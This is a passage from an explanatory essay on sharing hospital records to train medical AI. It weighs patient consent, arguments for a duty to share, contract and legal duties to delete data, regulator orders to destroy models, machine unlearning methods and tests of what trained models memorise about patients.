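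At least one American court case supports the same conclusion. In *US v Hollern*, a chiropractor's patients had signed forms that allowed recording for medical purposes. The chiropractor used the recordings to teach colleagues how to sell long courses of treatment, and was convicted under the federal wiretapping law. Training software is less objectionable, but a patient might not expect that use either when she signs a form about medical notes.

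Wiretapping laws matter here because the ordinary American law of informed consent, which covers treatment, probably doesn't apply. Gerke and Simon think a tool that only transcribes is unlikely to count as treatment. Some states have added their own rules. Texas requires providers to disclose AI they use in relation to a health service or treatment, according to *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026). A clinic could meet a rule like that by telling patients about the scribe without mentioning training.

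Ashoo also quotes a proposal by Mello and colleagues that the duty to notify patients about AI should depend on how serious the physical risk is and whether patients could act on the information. An AI scribe poses little physical risk, but a patient who knows about it can ask the doctor to switch it off. The second factor would work badly if extended to training, because a hospital that gives patients no choice could argue that it needn't tell them, since they couldn't act on the information.

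A patient may also agree to a recording because she thinks HIPAA protects it, without realising that HIPAA lets the clinic share a de-identified transcript. To share the audio, the clinic would have to disguise her voice first.

To make consent more meaningful, Gerke and Simon suggest a short video about the tool's benefits and risks, staff who can answer questions, and other ways of working for patients who refuse. The alternatives probably matter most, because XY's refusal failed when the doctor had no other plan for taking notes. A clinic could also ask about training separately, through its website, and not show the doctor the answer, since the doctor only needs to know whether to switch on the scribe. The clinic could have the vendor wait 30 days before training on any recording, so that a patient who regretted saying something could still have it deleted.

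## Whether patients have a duty to share their records

Asking patients for consent implies that they may refuse. Some philosophers think that refusing is often wrong when researchers only want existing records, because sharing them hardly burdens the patient and may help others a great deal. If they are right, the hospital in the worked case may have taken only records that its patients already had a duty to share.

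### The case for a duty

The philosopher Peter Singer argued that if you see a child drowning in a shallow pond, you ought to wade in, even though your clothes will get muddy. Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian (2016), in *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society*, call this a duty of easy rescue and extend it to groups. If everyone could post a vial containing a few millilitres of blood, and together the vials would end the blood shortage, each person ought to send one, even though a single vial would hardly help anyone.

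Applied to health records, the argument runs:

1. If a group can produce a large benefit at a small cost to each member, each member ought to contribute.
2. Research on health records produces large benefits, such as finding out which drugs have dangerous side effects.
3. Contributing a record costs a patient very little.
4. So each patient ought to contribute.

Other moral considerations can outweigh this duty, for instance if the research would make life worse for an already mistreated group. But the third premise looks plausible, because the patient doesn't have to do anything. Refusing also gives her little protection, because her record is already on the hospital's computers, where a thief could steal it whether or not researchers use it.

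Faden, Kass and colleagues (2013) argue in *An ethics framework for a learning health care system* that patients have a duty to help later patients as earlier patients helped them. Your doctor, for example, knows which drug to give you partly because of what happened to earlier patients. Fees, taxes and donations don't fulfil this duty, because money can't replace information about patients. The duty probably covers reviews of de-identified records if the work is reasonably likely to improve care and the data are secure. It doesn't cover trials of experimental devices, which patients may refuse. Patients interviewed for *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* expressed a similar view, describing sharing data as "giving something back".

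Robert Nozick objected to arguments of this kind in 1974, saying that people can't put you in their debt by giving you benefits you didn't ask for. The objection is weaker here because most patients seek treatment. It is stronger for an uninsured American who has received little from the health system and may receive little in future.

David Larson and colleagues at Stanford make a third argument, which the Radiological Society of North America describes in *Researchers Unveil Framework for Sharing Clinical Data in AI Era*. They say that, for secondary use, neither the patient nor the hospital really owns clinical data. Once the data have served the patient's care, everyone should treat them as a public good. Researchers may look "through" the data at how diseases work but not "at" the individual patient. Larson and colleagues would not require individual consent, or necessarily allow patients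 to opt out, as long as the hospital removes identifiers. In return, they would bar hospitals from selling data and recipients from trying to identify anyone. For example, a developer who noticed a patient's name on a necklace in a CT scan would have to tell the hospital.

Health records resemble public goods in one way, since training one model on them leaves them intact for the next developer. But a diary can also be photocopied without being used up, and its owner still has a say in who reads it. The argument for a duty to share therefore depends on the claim that removing identifiers protects everything the patient has a legitimate interest in.

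### What sharing costs a patient

Porsdam Mann and colleagues estimated patients' risk of having their records exposed, using the US government's list of breaches that affected at least 500 people from the end of 2009 to April 2016. Breaches at healthcare providers exposed an average of 68,735 records a year in a population of about 319 million, a yearly risk of about 0.02 percent. The yearly risk of injury on American roads was about 0.7 percent, or 35 times higher.

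In the worked case, 0.02 percent a year means about 20 of the 100,000 patients, or five during the 90 days that the developer holds the records. Even that may overestimate the risk from sharing, because the figure counts breaches that would have happened without any research. Nobody knows how many extra breaches sharing causes. Any records stolen from the developer would also lack names.

In another respect, the figure is too low because it leaves out companies that manage data for hospitals or supply their record systems. These companies were responsible for the vast majority of the exposed records. Porsdam Mann and colleagues excluded them because such companies don't carry out health research. That was reasonable in 2016, but some of them, such as Epic, now train models on patients' histories. Including every source raises the average to 1,067,114 records a year, or about 335 per 100,000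 people. Three companies accounted for most of that total, so a single large breach can greatly change the average.

The benefit could still far outweigh the loss of privacy. Xu and colleagues' figures imply that 2,000 to 4,000 of every 100,000 adult inpatients develop acute kidney injury and die in hospital. A model that prevented one in a hundred of these deaths would save 20 to 40 people. If sharing the data exposed 20 records, most of which nobody would misuse, few people would think that too many. But no study mentioned so far shows that a kidney model saves lives, and Porsdam Mann and colleagues accept that the duty requires less of people as the benefit becomes less likely.

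They also limit the argument to research with minimal risk. For riskier work, such as studies of rare diseases or mental health, they would normally ask for consent where practicable. They want a public fund to compensate anyone harmed by a breach, without the person having to prove fault, so that the whole population shares a cost that would otherwise fall on a few unlucky patients.

### Ploug's objections

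Thomas Ploug, one of the philosophers who proposed meta consent, rejects the argument in *In Defence of informed consent for health record research* (2020). He points out that the first premise demands much more than rescue. You ought to save a drowning child, but you have no duty to buy an inflatable unicorn for a child who is happily bathing, even if the toy is cheap and would delight the child. Defenders can respond by limiting the premise to benefits that prevent serious harm. The premise would then still cover a model that prevented deaths from kidney injury.

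Ploug also objects that research on records often prevents no harm. A study may confirm what doctors already know, find nothing or never influence treatment. People who want to prevent harm could give blood or donate to famine relief instead. Ploug therefore thinks that helping research is an imperfect duty, meaning that people ought to help others but may choose whom to help and how. On this view, Ruth Keller could refuse the kidney project and give blood instead without failing in her duty.

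The uncertainty about benefits is a serious problem for defenders of the duty, but the point about alternatives is less convincing. Ruth Keller could share her record and still give as much blood or money, so she would need some other reason to refuse.

Ploug thinks patients may have a reason to refuse, because breaches are not the only risk. Patients worry about their privacy, and in several surveys 12 to 15 percent said they had withheld information from health professionals because of this. Research can also add to the stigma of an illness. As an example, Ploug cites a study that found people with a body mass index between 30 and 40 cost the health system about €1,400 a year more than average. Such findings can hurt people even if nobody identifies any patient in the data.

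Some of these problems hardly apply to a kidney model, and one patient's refusal would rarely prevent them. They may be better reasons for an ethics committee to reject a project than for a patient to withhold her record. Ploug replies that a committee doesn't know each patient's values and can't weigh the risks for her. The surveys about withheld information are more worrying, because a patient who hides something from her doctor may get the wrong treatment. But their questions were about privacy in general, so they don't show how many more patients would withhold information because of research.

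### Whether refusals would spoil the research

The kidney model would work just as well without Ruth Keller's record, so it isn't obvious why her refusal would matter. The best answer from defenders of a duty to share is consent bias. If patients who refuse differ from those who agree, the results may be wrong for everyone, especially for people like those who refused.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite a review of 17 studies in which patients who consented differed from those who didn't in age, sex, race, education, income and health, in ways that researchers couldn't predict. In a later review, only about half of patients consented. When Hamburg's cancer registry began to require consent, registrations fell by 70 percent and research using the registry stopped.

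Ploug replies that differences between the groups don't always produce misleading results, and that statisticians can partly correct for them. Mark Rothstein and Abigail Shoben used a hypothetical study to argue that the problem is usually small, but Rolf Groenwold and colleagues then showed that other assumptions about the same study could make it very large. Researchers can't examine the missing records to settle the disagreement.

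Ploug also argues that consent bias can't create a duty to take part, and at most gives a reason to enforce an existing duty. That seems hasty. If a refusal makes the model less accurate for other patients, it leaves them worse off, and the rescue principle requires people to spare others serious harm when doing so places little burden on themselves.

If the hospital offers an opt-out, consent bias in the kidney model's data may be modest. Suppose half the hospital's patients came from the highest socioeconomic group and half from the lowest, and they opted out at the rates at which people in the Health Foundation poll would share nothing (16 and 39 percent). The poorer group's share of the records would fall from 50 to 42 percent, but the developer would still have about 30,500 of their records. Asking for signed consent would probably lose many more people, including those who don't mind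 sharing but never return the form. Consent bias is therefore a better reason to choose an opt-out over signed consent than to give patients no choice.

### Whether the argument extends to medical AI

Müller (2022), in *Is there a civic duty to support medical AI development*, thinks the case for a duty to share records with AI developers is weaker than its defenders assume. One reason is that sharing a record does not itself rescue anyone. If a model later helps to save a patient, the rescuer is the doctor who uses it, perhaps years after the developer trained it. Defenders can reply that blood donors also give before anyone knows who will need their blood.

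Müller's other reasons concern what a finished model might do. It could give wrong advice or work badly for groups with few records in the training data. An attacker could change a scan in ways a doctor wouldn't notice but that would make the software give a wrong diagnosis. Compulsory sharing wouldn't remove every bias, since some come from wrongly coded diagnoses or from doctors who trust software too readily. Defenders of a duty to share can say that these are reasons to test a model before using it, because the risks fall on the patients it helps to treat and not on those whose records trained it. They have more trouble answering Müller's point that the benefits may go mainly to people who can pay.

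Müller would let a duty to share override consent only if a project met seven conditions, which few projects do.

| Müller's condition | The worked case |
| --- | --- |
| The combination of data makes re-identification difficult | Doubtful, because long medical histories are often unique |
| Security makes breaches improbable | Unknown, although nothing leaked |
| The developer uses only the data it needs | Unknown |
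| The model is unlikely to endanger people or discriminate against them | Depends on how well it works for different groups |
| Every citizen can benefit from the model and the knowledge behind it, without legal or economic barriers | Unlikely in variant (d) |
| The developer and hospital are open about the project | No, because nobody told the patients |
| Nobody reuses the data for other purposes without consent | Probably, because the developer deletes its copy |

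Defenders may reasonably object that the fifth condition is too strict, because few new drugs would meet it. They can't make the same objection to openness, which would put little burden on the hospital.

### Whether a duty lets the hospital share without asking

Even if patients have a duty to share their records, that duty alone doesn't entitle the hospital to share them without asking. Similarly, a charity may not take money from your bank account even if you have a duty to give to famine relief.

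Porsdam Mann and colleagues reply that states already make people contribute to the common good through taxes, jury duty and quarantine. These examples show that compulsion is sometimes justified, but a legislature imposes these duties publicly, and people know when they are performing them. The examples therefore support an open scheme with a basis in law, such as the European Health Data Space, much more than a private arrangement between a hospital and a company.

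Ploug also doubts that sharing records is like paying taxes. Tax money contains no personal information and can pay for almost anything, while a health record is personal and contributes directly to a particular project. Ploug concludes that the patient should choose which projects to support. Müller adds that a government can refund misspent taxes but can't take back leaked medical information.

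A better comparison for the defenders might be a rope beside the pond. You may use it to save the child without the owner's permission if she is away, but if she is next to you and there is time, you should at least tell her what you are doing. The hospital had time to tell its patients. Asking all 100,000 for permission might have been expensive, but a public notice would have been cheap.

Defenders of a duty to share largely agree that hospitals should be open with patients about how their records are used. Faden and colleagues say that hospitals should tell patients which projects are under way and how staff are conducting them. Porsdam Mann and colleagues consider public information crucial to any scheme that does without consent. These defenders might well approve of the transfer in the worked case, but they would have trouble defending the hospital's failure to tell patients about it.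 In variant (c) the hospital also promised to ask patients, and a patient's duty to help strangers doesn't release the hospital from that promise. The arguments for a duty also don't rule out a right to refuse, even when sharing barely burdens the patient.

### When a company sells the model

In variant (d) the developer sells the model. If patients have a duty to share, they owe it to later patients, not to the company, and the company's profit doesn't by itself cancel the duty. Blood donors still help patients even though blood services buy bags and testing kits from companies that make a profit. Price does matter, because if only rich hospitals can afford the model, fewer patients benefit and the argument for sharing is weaker.

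Faden and colleagues' argument also creates obligations for companies. They think everyone in the health system, including drug companies, should add to what doctors know. A developer that learned from 100,000 patients and kept all its findings secret would benefit from other people's contributions without making one.

Many patients who want to help are suspicious of companies. The older New Zealanders interviewed for *Contribution and legacy* hoped their data would improve treatments but didn't trust private firms with it. An interviewee in *Secondary use under the European Health Data Space* feared people would "pay twice", once with their data and again for expensive medicines.

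This is partly a worry about exploitation, or taking unfair advantage of someone. *Sharing Patient Data Without Exploiting Patients* (McCoy, Joffe and Emanuel, 2020) identifies the main risk to patients as exposure of their health information, which can lead to embarrassment, stigma and discrimination. In an article by Kusterbeck on hospitals' data sharing, Matthew McCoy objects that patients bear the risks while companies and health systems get the benefits. Someone can be exploited and still benefit, as a worker on unfair wages may be better off than with no job. So the objection could apply even if the kidney model later helps the patient.

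Larson and colleagues would let a company profit from its own work but not from the data. These profits are hard to separate because a buyer pays one price for the finished model. If other developers could get the same records on the same terms, competition would limit how much the company could charge for anything but its own skill. With exclusive access, the company could also charge for being the only one with the data. This may be why Larson and colleagues object especially to exclusive deals.

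A hospital could also demand something in return. *You hoped we would sleep walk into accepting the collection*, an analysis of the NHS's abandoned care.data plan, criticises the idea of charging companies only the cost of access. It argues that a new drug is not enough, because people in other countries also get the drug without supplying any data. The NHS could instead have required lower prices for the resulting products.

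In variant (d), the hospital could ask for free use of the model, which would benefit its own future patients, or for a price that poorer hospitals could afford, which would partly meet Müller's fifth condition. It could also ask for a share of the profits to spend on kidney care. Paying patients directly would achieve little. If the developer made $10 million and divided a tenth of it among the 100,000 patients, each would get $10.

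Individual hospitals may bargain badly, or mainly for their own benefit. *Lung cancer screening with AI can discover cures for many early diseases* proposes a public utility that would give researchers access to donated lung scans while the scans stay where they were taken. Such a utility could set the same terms for every company.

Better terms would make the exchange fairer, but patients would still need to know about it. McCoy wants hospitals to share the benefits, tell patients about plans to share their data, and let them opt out. American hospitals are often not ready to do this. Brian Jackson, Bonnie Kaplan and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 24 people who lead work on data systems at healthcare organisations. Kusterbeck reports that most of the organisations had no specific policy on sharing clinical data externally, even with companies, and that many of the leaders indicated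 their hospitals lacked a good technical way to let patients opt out.

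## What deletion after training removes

The developer in the worked case deletes the patients' records on day 90, but by then it has made several other files from them. An ordinary promise to delete the data covers only some of those files.

### The copies in the worked case

The hospital's files arrive in the developer's online storage, which makes a backup every night. An engineer writes a program that corrects units, removes duplicate tests and turns each hospital stay into tokens, and saves the result as a new dataset. A second program labels each stay according to whether the patient developed kidney injury. During training, the software keeps a log of its progress. Every few hours it also saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, so that a crash doesn't waste the whole run.

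| Copy | What it holds | Does a promise to "delete the data after training" cover it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delivered files | The records as the hospital sent them | Yes |
| Backups | The same records | Yes, though perhaps only when the system next overwrites them |
| Cleaned dataset | The same histories as tokens | It should, but the developer may regard this as its own work |
| Labels | Which patients developed kidney injury, and when | Unclear, especially if they are in a separate file |
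| Logs | Progress reports, and sometimes pieces of records that caused errors | Probably not, unless the contract mentions them |
| Checkpoints | Weights from earlier in training | No |
| Final weights | The finished model | No |

Logs are easy to forget when deleting patient data. If someone had typed Ruth Keller's creatinine as 19 instead of 1.9, the cleaning program might have rejected the value and copied the whole row into an error log for an engineer to check. The developer could then delete every dataset on day 90 and still have part of her record. A hospital can prevent this by listing the files the developer must delete, including logs, in the contract. It will rarely ask the developer to delete the final weights, because they are what the developer wanted from the deal.

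### Duties to delete

The developer in the worked case has no duties under HIPAA, so the 90-day limit must come from the contract or from the developer's own policy. (The Royal Free's agreement with DeepMind also had a destruction clause.)

HHS's *Do the HIPAA Rules require a CSP to maintain ePHI* explains that when a vendor handles identifiable records for a hospital, their contract must require the vendor to return or destroy the records when the contract ends, if feasible. The regulation, which Bricker reproduces, applies to records that the vendor still holds "in any form" and forbids it to keep copies. It plainly covers backups and cleaned datasets, but it would cover a model's weights only if they contain identifiable information about patients.

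If the model's weights contain patient information, the vendor could say that removing it isn't feasible. But the contract must then keep protecting the information and limit its use to the purposes that make destruction infeasible. HHS gives the example of another law requiring the vendor to keep the records. Selling the model to other hospitals would hardly fit that exception, so vendors have a strong incentive to claim that their weights contain no patient information.

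The GDPR gives patients a right to have their data erased, but HIPAA does not, though technical papers sometimes claim otherwise. For instance, *GRIN+* (2026), which proposes a way to remove medical data from models, says that both laws grant a "Right to be Forgotten". Under the GDPR's storage limitation principle, a controller may keep personal data only for as long as its purpose requires, or longer for research with safeguards. Under Article 17, a patient can demand erasure in certain circumstances, for instance if she withdraws the consent that the controller relied on or if the controller used her data unlawfully. The controller can refuse if erasure would seriously impair research. Removing one record out of 100,000 would hardly do that, so a controller would have weak grounds for refusing Ruth Keller, but stronger grounds if thousands of patients asked.

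The European Health Data Space regulation requires records in a secure environment to be deleted within six months after the permit to use them expires. A permit can last ten years, and the access body can extend it once by up to ten more. If a patient opts out in the first year, too late to affect that permit, her record could still be in use long afterwards. Deleting the records wouldn't affect a trained model that the developer had permission to take out of the environment.

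### Reasons to keep the records

Deletion makes results harder to check. A researcher who doubted the kidney model's accuracy would want to train it again on the same records. Under the European regulation, the access body deletes the dataset but can store the "formula" for creating it. Someone could then rebuild the dataset from the hospitals' originals, although it might differ if the hospitals had since corrected or removed records.

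The records also help explain the model's errors. Suppose in five years doctors notice the model missing kidney injury in patients on a particular drug. They can confirm the fault by testing the model on new patients' data, but they need the original records to find out whether the training data had too few such patients or mislabelled them.

A program that predicts kidney injury may also count as a medical device. Under EU rules, manufacturers must keep technical documentation for at least ten years after they put the last device on the market. It has to show how they designed and tested the product. The rules don't clearly require them to include every training record, but a cautious company might keep them all.

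Courts can forbid deletion too. In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, because the *New York Times* and other publishers were suing it over copyright. The order applied to new conversations until September. In the worked case, if a patient sued the developer before day 90, the developer might therefore have to keep everyone's records for years.

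The hospital could meet most of these needs itself, apart from litigation. It still has the originals, so it could store a list of the records it sent and the version of each. The developer would then have little reason to keep its own copy.

### How anyone knows that deletion happened

Developers usually certify deletion with a signed statement of what they deleted, when and how. Revenue Cycle Advisor's *Terminating a business associate contract* (2021) recommends that hospitals ask vendors for such proof. HHS's *Sample Business Associate Agreement Provisions* includes a term that lets HHS inspect the vendor's books and records, but patients have no similar right.

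The hospital couldn't confirm deletion by searching the developer's storage, because an engineer might have a copy on a laptop. Facebook faced this problem when it asked Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, to destroy data about Facebook users. The consultancy certified that it had, but in 2018 journalists reported that some of the data still existed, which Cambridge Analytica denied.

Secure environments are easier to check because the developer never has its own copy. The European regulation requires access bodies to review whatever users want to download, have the environments audited regularly, and keep access logs for at least a year. An auditor can see who opened the records and what users downloaded, but can't prove that nobody photographed a screen.

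### American orders to delete models

The FTC has sometimes ordered companies to delete models as well as data. An early order, in the Cambridge Analytica case, covered any algorithm that came even partly from the Facebook data, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). In January 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. Everalbum had 90 days to destroy every model it had built "in whole or in part" with improperly obtained data. A year later the company, by then called Paravision, reported that it had done so.

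The phrase "in whole or in part" makes the rule simple to apply, because nobody has to work out what the model retained. The rule is also severe, because if the hospital in the worked case had unlawfully included a few hundred records, such an order would require the whole kidney model to be destroyed.

The FTC may be moving away from this remedy. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which in 2014 had given about three million user photos to Clarifai, a face-recognition company. The users didn't know, and the transfer broke OkCupid's privacy policy, so the case resembles variant (c). The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that the settlement included no financial penalty and that Clarifai was not accused of wrongdoing. On the day the FTC released the settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said people view deleting data and algorithms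 as "the more extreme measures", according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*.

Clarifai deleted the photos anyway. It certified this to the FTC on 7 April and later told the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on them (*AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny*, The Star, 2026). By then it had held the photos for up to twelve years. The FTC still orders companies to delete data. In June, after a breach exposed the information of more than 10.1 million students, it ordered an education company to delete data it didn't need (*FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach*, Mealey's, 2026).

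Other regulators have acted against models. In January 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a customer-scoring model it had built from data that another payment company, Kakao Pay, had passed on without its users' consent.

### The European approach: Opinion 28/2024

European regulators first ask whether the model itself contains personal data. In the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), Europe's data protection authorities conclude that weights are not always anonymous, even though they are only numbers. Training can leave information about people "absorbed" in the weights, and someone may be able to extract it.

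A model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely, for every person in the training data, that someone could extract that person's data from the weights or that the data could appear in answers to queries. Regulators apply the GDPR's usual test for anonymous data, and should look at how the developer prepared the data, whether it tested the model against attacks and who can access the model. The kidney model might therefore pass if it stayed on a hospital's own computers but fail if the developer published the weights.

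If the developer had no legal basis for the training, a regulator can fine it or order it to erase the records concerned. Where that isn't possible, the regulator can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate. It may accept retraining instead. The consequences for later use depend on who is using the model and what it contains:

- If the developer keeps using a model that contains personal data, regulators decide case by case whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful too.
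- If someone else uses such a model, like a hospital that buys it in variant (d), regulators ask whether the buyer properly checked how the developer had trained it.
- If the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, and the unlawful training shouldn't affect its later use.

The last rule is quite generous to developers. A company could use records unlawfully, produce a model that retains nothing about anyone and keep selling it, although regulators could still punish the training. The FTC's orders in the Everalbum and Cambridge Analytica cases took away what the companies had gained, whereas the European opinion is mainly meant to protect information that is still in the model.

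The opinion also applies only to training that lacks a legal basis, and it excludes failures to inform people. In the worked case, a European hospital's main problem would be that it hadn't told its patients, so the opinion doesn't cover what should happen to the kidney model.

### Exact unlearning and what it costs

A patient may want only her own record removed from the model. Velli (2024), commenting on the opinion, notes that erasure can be technically complex for a model that has learned from the data. Attempts at such erasure are called unlearning. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) sets a strict standard for it. Training involves chance, so the same records can produce many different models. Unlearning succeeds if the models it could produce, and the probability of each, are the same as if the developer had never used the record.

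Retraining without the record meets this standard but takes a lot of computation. Bourtoule and colleagues reduce the computation by splitting the data into parts, called shards, and training a separate model on each. The models then vote on each prediction. When someone withdraws, the developer retrains only the model that used her record.

Suppose the kidney model takes 100 hours to train on 100,000 patients' records. The developer splits the records into 20 shards of 5,000, and training on each shard takes five hours. If Ruth Keller withdraws, the developer removes her record and retrains only on her shard, which takes five hours instead of 100.

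The developer can save more time with checkpoints by dividing each shard into ten slices, adding them to the training one at a time and saving the weights before each addition. To remove Ruth Keller's data, it goes back to the last checkpoint before her slice and continues training without her records. If every step makes the same number of passes through all the slices added so far, retraining takes 70 percent of the full time on average, or three and a half hours.

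The savings shrink quickly when several patients withdraw together, because their records are probably in different shards. The next table leaves out the checkpoints.

| Patients who withdraw together | Shards to retrain, on average | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 of 20 | 5 |
| 20 | 13 of 20 | 64 |
| 60 | 19 of 20 | 95 |

Sixty patients are only 0.06 percent of the total, but 25 percent of people in the Health Foundation poll said they would share none of their health data. If anyone could ask to be removed, the number of requests could easily wipe out the savings.

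Splitting the data can also make the model less accurate, since each part of the model learns from fewer patients. Bourtoule and colleagues removed records from a model of shopping data 4.63 times as fast as full retraining would, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, removal was only 1.36 times as fast and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced the drop in accuracy to about two points.

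Recent work has improved the method without removing the trade-off. In a test on land-cover data in *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026), going from 5 shards to 200 cut the time to retrain one shard from 3.4 seconds to 0.03, while accuracy fell from 72.0 to 70.6 percent. S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026), in *IDSISA*, group records that people are likely to withdraw together, so that a typical request affects two to five shards out of ten instead of eight or nine. An image model then took 81 minutes to unlearn the data in a request, compared with eight to ten hours for full retraining.

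S K and colleagues also use the other shards' predictions to retrain shards, which recovers some accuracy. But if someone whose data is in one of those other shards later withdraws, the developer has to retrain that shard and every shard trained on its predictions.

A more basic problem with exact unlearning in the worked case is that retraining the model without Ruth Keller requires the other patients' records, which the developer deleted on day 90. The developer would have to ask the hospital for them again, and it would need a way to tell which record was hers, which de-identification may have removed. A promise to delete everyone's records early therefore conflicts with a promise to remove individuals from the model later.

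### Approximate unlearning and how researchers test it

Approximate methods adjust the finished weights instead. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses training by shifting the weights so that the model gets worse at predicting the patient's record. Other methods also train on some of the remaining records, to stop the model from getting worse at everything. Approximate methods are popular because they need little compute. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that using more shards reduces the compute needed for each deletion but leaves the developer with more models to train and store. Approximate methods avoid the extra models but don't guarantee that the record's influence has gone.

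Researchers therefore compare the result with a model trained from scratch without the records. Sharma, Chunchu and colleagues (2026), in *REMEDI*, did this with models that predict ten diagnoses, including acute kidney failure, from hospital notes. They trained the models on 30,257 records and in one test removed 128. The scores below are for one of their two models and run from 0 to 1, where higher means more accurate. Sharma and colleagues rated SCRUB the best method overall.

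| Model | Score on new records | Score on the 128 removed records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Retrained without the 128 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| SCRUB | 0.62 | 0.65 |

Gradient ascent destroyed the model. SCRUB kept it working, but the results are poor evidence of forgetting. The model did slightly better than before on the records it was supposed to forget, while the retrained model did worse.

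Sharma and colleagues also ran a membership inference test, which uses the model's behaviour to infer whether a record was in the training data. On their scale, 0 means the test does no better than guessing and 1 means it is always right. The original model scored 0.04, so the test could hardly detect the 128 records even before unlearning. A low score afterwards is therefore almost no evidence that the unlearning worked.

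If a model can answer questions, a better test is to ask it about the patients it was meant to forget. In *AMNESIA*, Davoudi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 8,820 notes from published case reports and tried four methods of making it forget randomly chosen patients. Two barely worked. A third left the model repeating the same words, and so did the fourth once it had to remove a fifth of the patients. New questions could still recover information about patients the model had supposedly forgotten. Davoudi and colleagues warn that a company relying on these methods would have a "false sense of privacy compliance".

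Removing some patients' data can also make a model worse at answering questions about the patients who remain. When Davoudi and colleagues removed 441 cancer patients, two of the methods left the model scoring about 0.83 out of 1 on questions about the remaining cancer patients. When they removed 2,205, more than four-fifths of all the cancer patients, the score fell to about 0.37. A few withdrawals would do much less damage, but each would matter more if only a handful of patients in the training data had the disease, as might happen with a rare one.

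### Whether deletion undoes a wrong

Suppose the hospital in the worked case wronged its patients by sharing their records without telling them. Deleting the records on day 90 doesn't change that, just as a neighbour who took your bicycle without asking still did so even if she returns it. The deletion isn't an apology either, because the developer planned it from the start. It also doesn't make the engineer in variant (b) forget what was in the records, or undo the hospital's broken promise in variant (c).

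Deletion limits the later risk of a breach. On Porsdam Mann and colleagues' rough figures, breaches would expose about five of the 100,000 patients' records within 90 days and about 200 within ten years. This difference is a good reason to insist on deletion, especially in variant (a), where a thief would also get patients' names.

Perfect unlearning would leave the model just as it would have been without Ruth Keller's data. If part of her complaint is that the company is still using what it took from her, unlearning seems to resolve that part. But it wouldn't change the fact that the hospital never told her. The company might also keep benefits that unlearning can't remove, such as knowing which blood tests were useful or money it raised on the strength of the model.

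Destroying the whole model would take a helpful tool away from doctors who did nothing wrong, and some later patients might get worse care. Many of the 100,000 patients would probably rather keep the model and have the company pay a fine. The case for destroying it is stronger if the weights expose patients, or if the company broke the law deliberately and a fine wouldn't take away its profit.

Deletion can also make a wrong harder to put right. If nobody keeps a list of whose records the developer used, the hospital can't tell Ruth Keller that hers was one of them, and she may never know she has anything to complain about. The hospital should keep that list securely after the developer has deleted everything else.

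## What a trained model retains about patients

The kidney model's weights remain after day 90, and they would be slightly different if the hospital had never shared the records. Someone with access to the model might therefore be able to extract facts about individual patients. Researchers have tried this on several kinds of medical model, with very different results.

### Learning medicine and memorising patients

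Memorisation means that a model retains details of particular training records, as distinct from general patterns. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with tuberculosis. A model should suggest tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with a cough and weight loss, but not for a 36-year-old with only high blood pressure and knee pain just because that patient had tuberculosis in the training data.

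A correct prediction about a patient doesn't show that the model has memorised her record. If someone enters Ruth Keller's prescriptions and they include insulin, a good model will predict diabetes even if the developer trained it only on other people's records.

Single predictions can be hard to interpret. When Tonekaboni and colleagues entered part of a record with a very low count of one type of immune cell, their model predicted HIV in over 30 percent of its attempts, but a doctor might have suspected HIV too. For a 48-year-old who had come to an emergency department with a history of falls, the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31 percent of attempts. The researchers flagged this case because they saw no relevant clue in the record. But heavy drinking is a common cause of falls, so the model may have learned the link from other patients.

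### How researchers test for memorisation

The usual solution is to compare training patients with held-out patients, who come from the same source but whose records the developer kept out of training. If the model predicts depression equally well for both groups, it is probably relying on general patterns. If it does better for the training patients and the groups are otherwise alike, the difference suggests memorisation.

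Membership inference tests whether a record was in a model's training data. It can work because training may reduce the penalty for wrong predictions more on the records used in training than on others. A tester can run Ruth Keller's record through the finished model and see whether the penalty is unusually low. If the developer had trained the model only on breast cancer patients, a positive result would reveal her diagnosis, but for the kidney model it would reveal only that she had been a patient at the hospital. The tester also needs much of her record to run the test, so they probably already know more about her than the result would add.

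Planted markers, which researchers call canaries, give cleaner evidence. Before training, researchers add a random label, A or B, to each patient's record. Nothing about a patient's health can predict the label, so a model that recovers it more often than chance must have retained something about individual records. But researchers have to train a new model on the marked records, so they can't use this test on a model that a hospital has already bought.

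### Stibbe and colleagues' tests on coded records

In November 2026, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues published the study closest to the worked case, *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*. They trained a model on the records of 228,508 patients in MIMIC-IV, a research collection of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. Like the kidney model, it learns from medical events converted into tokens. They tested it early in training, when it predicted held-out records best, and again at the end of the four-day run.

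In one test, the model received up to 400 tokens of a patient's history and predicted the next 100. The test covered 3,000 patients from the training data and 3,000 held-out patients. More history improved the model's predictions for both groups. The gap between the groups was largest in the two later versions of the model when they received 320 to 400 tokens. They predicted 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more tokens correctly for training patients, which is less than one extra token per patient.

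Another test used 300 training patients and 300 held-out patients who had been diagnosed with depression. The researchers gave the model just enough of the start of each history to distinguish it from every other history in the training data, leaving out any mention of depression. They then generated 20 continuations for each patient and counted how many included the diagnosis.

| Patients | In the training data | Held out |
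| --- | --- | --- |
| With a depression diagnosis | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| Without one | 11.0% | 12.0% |

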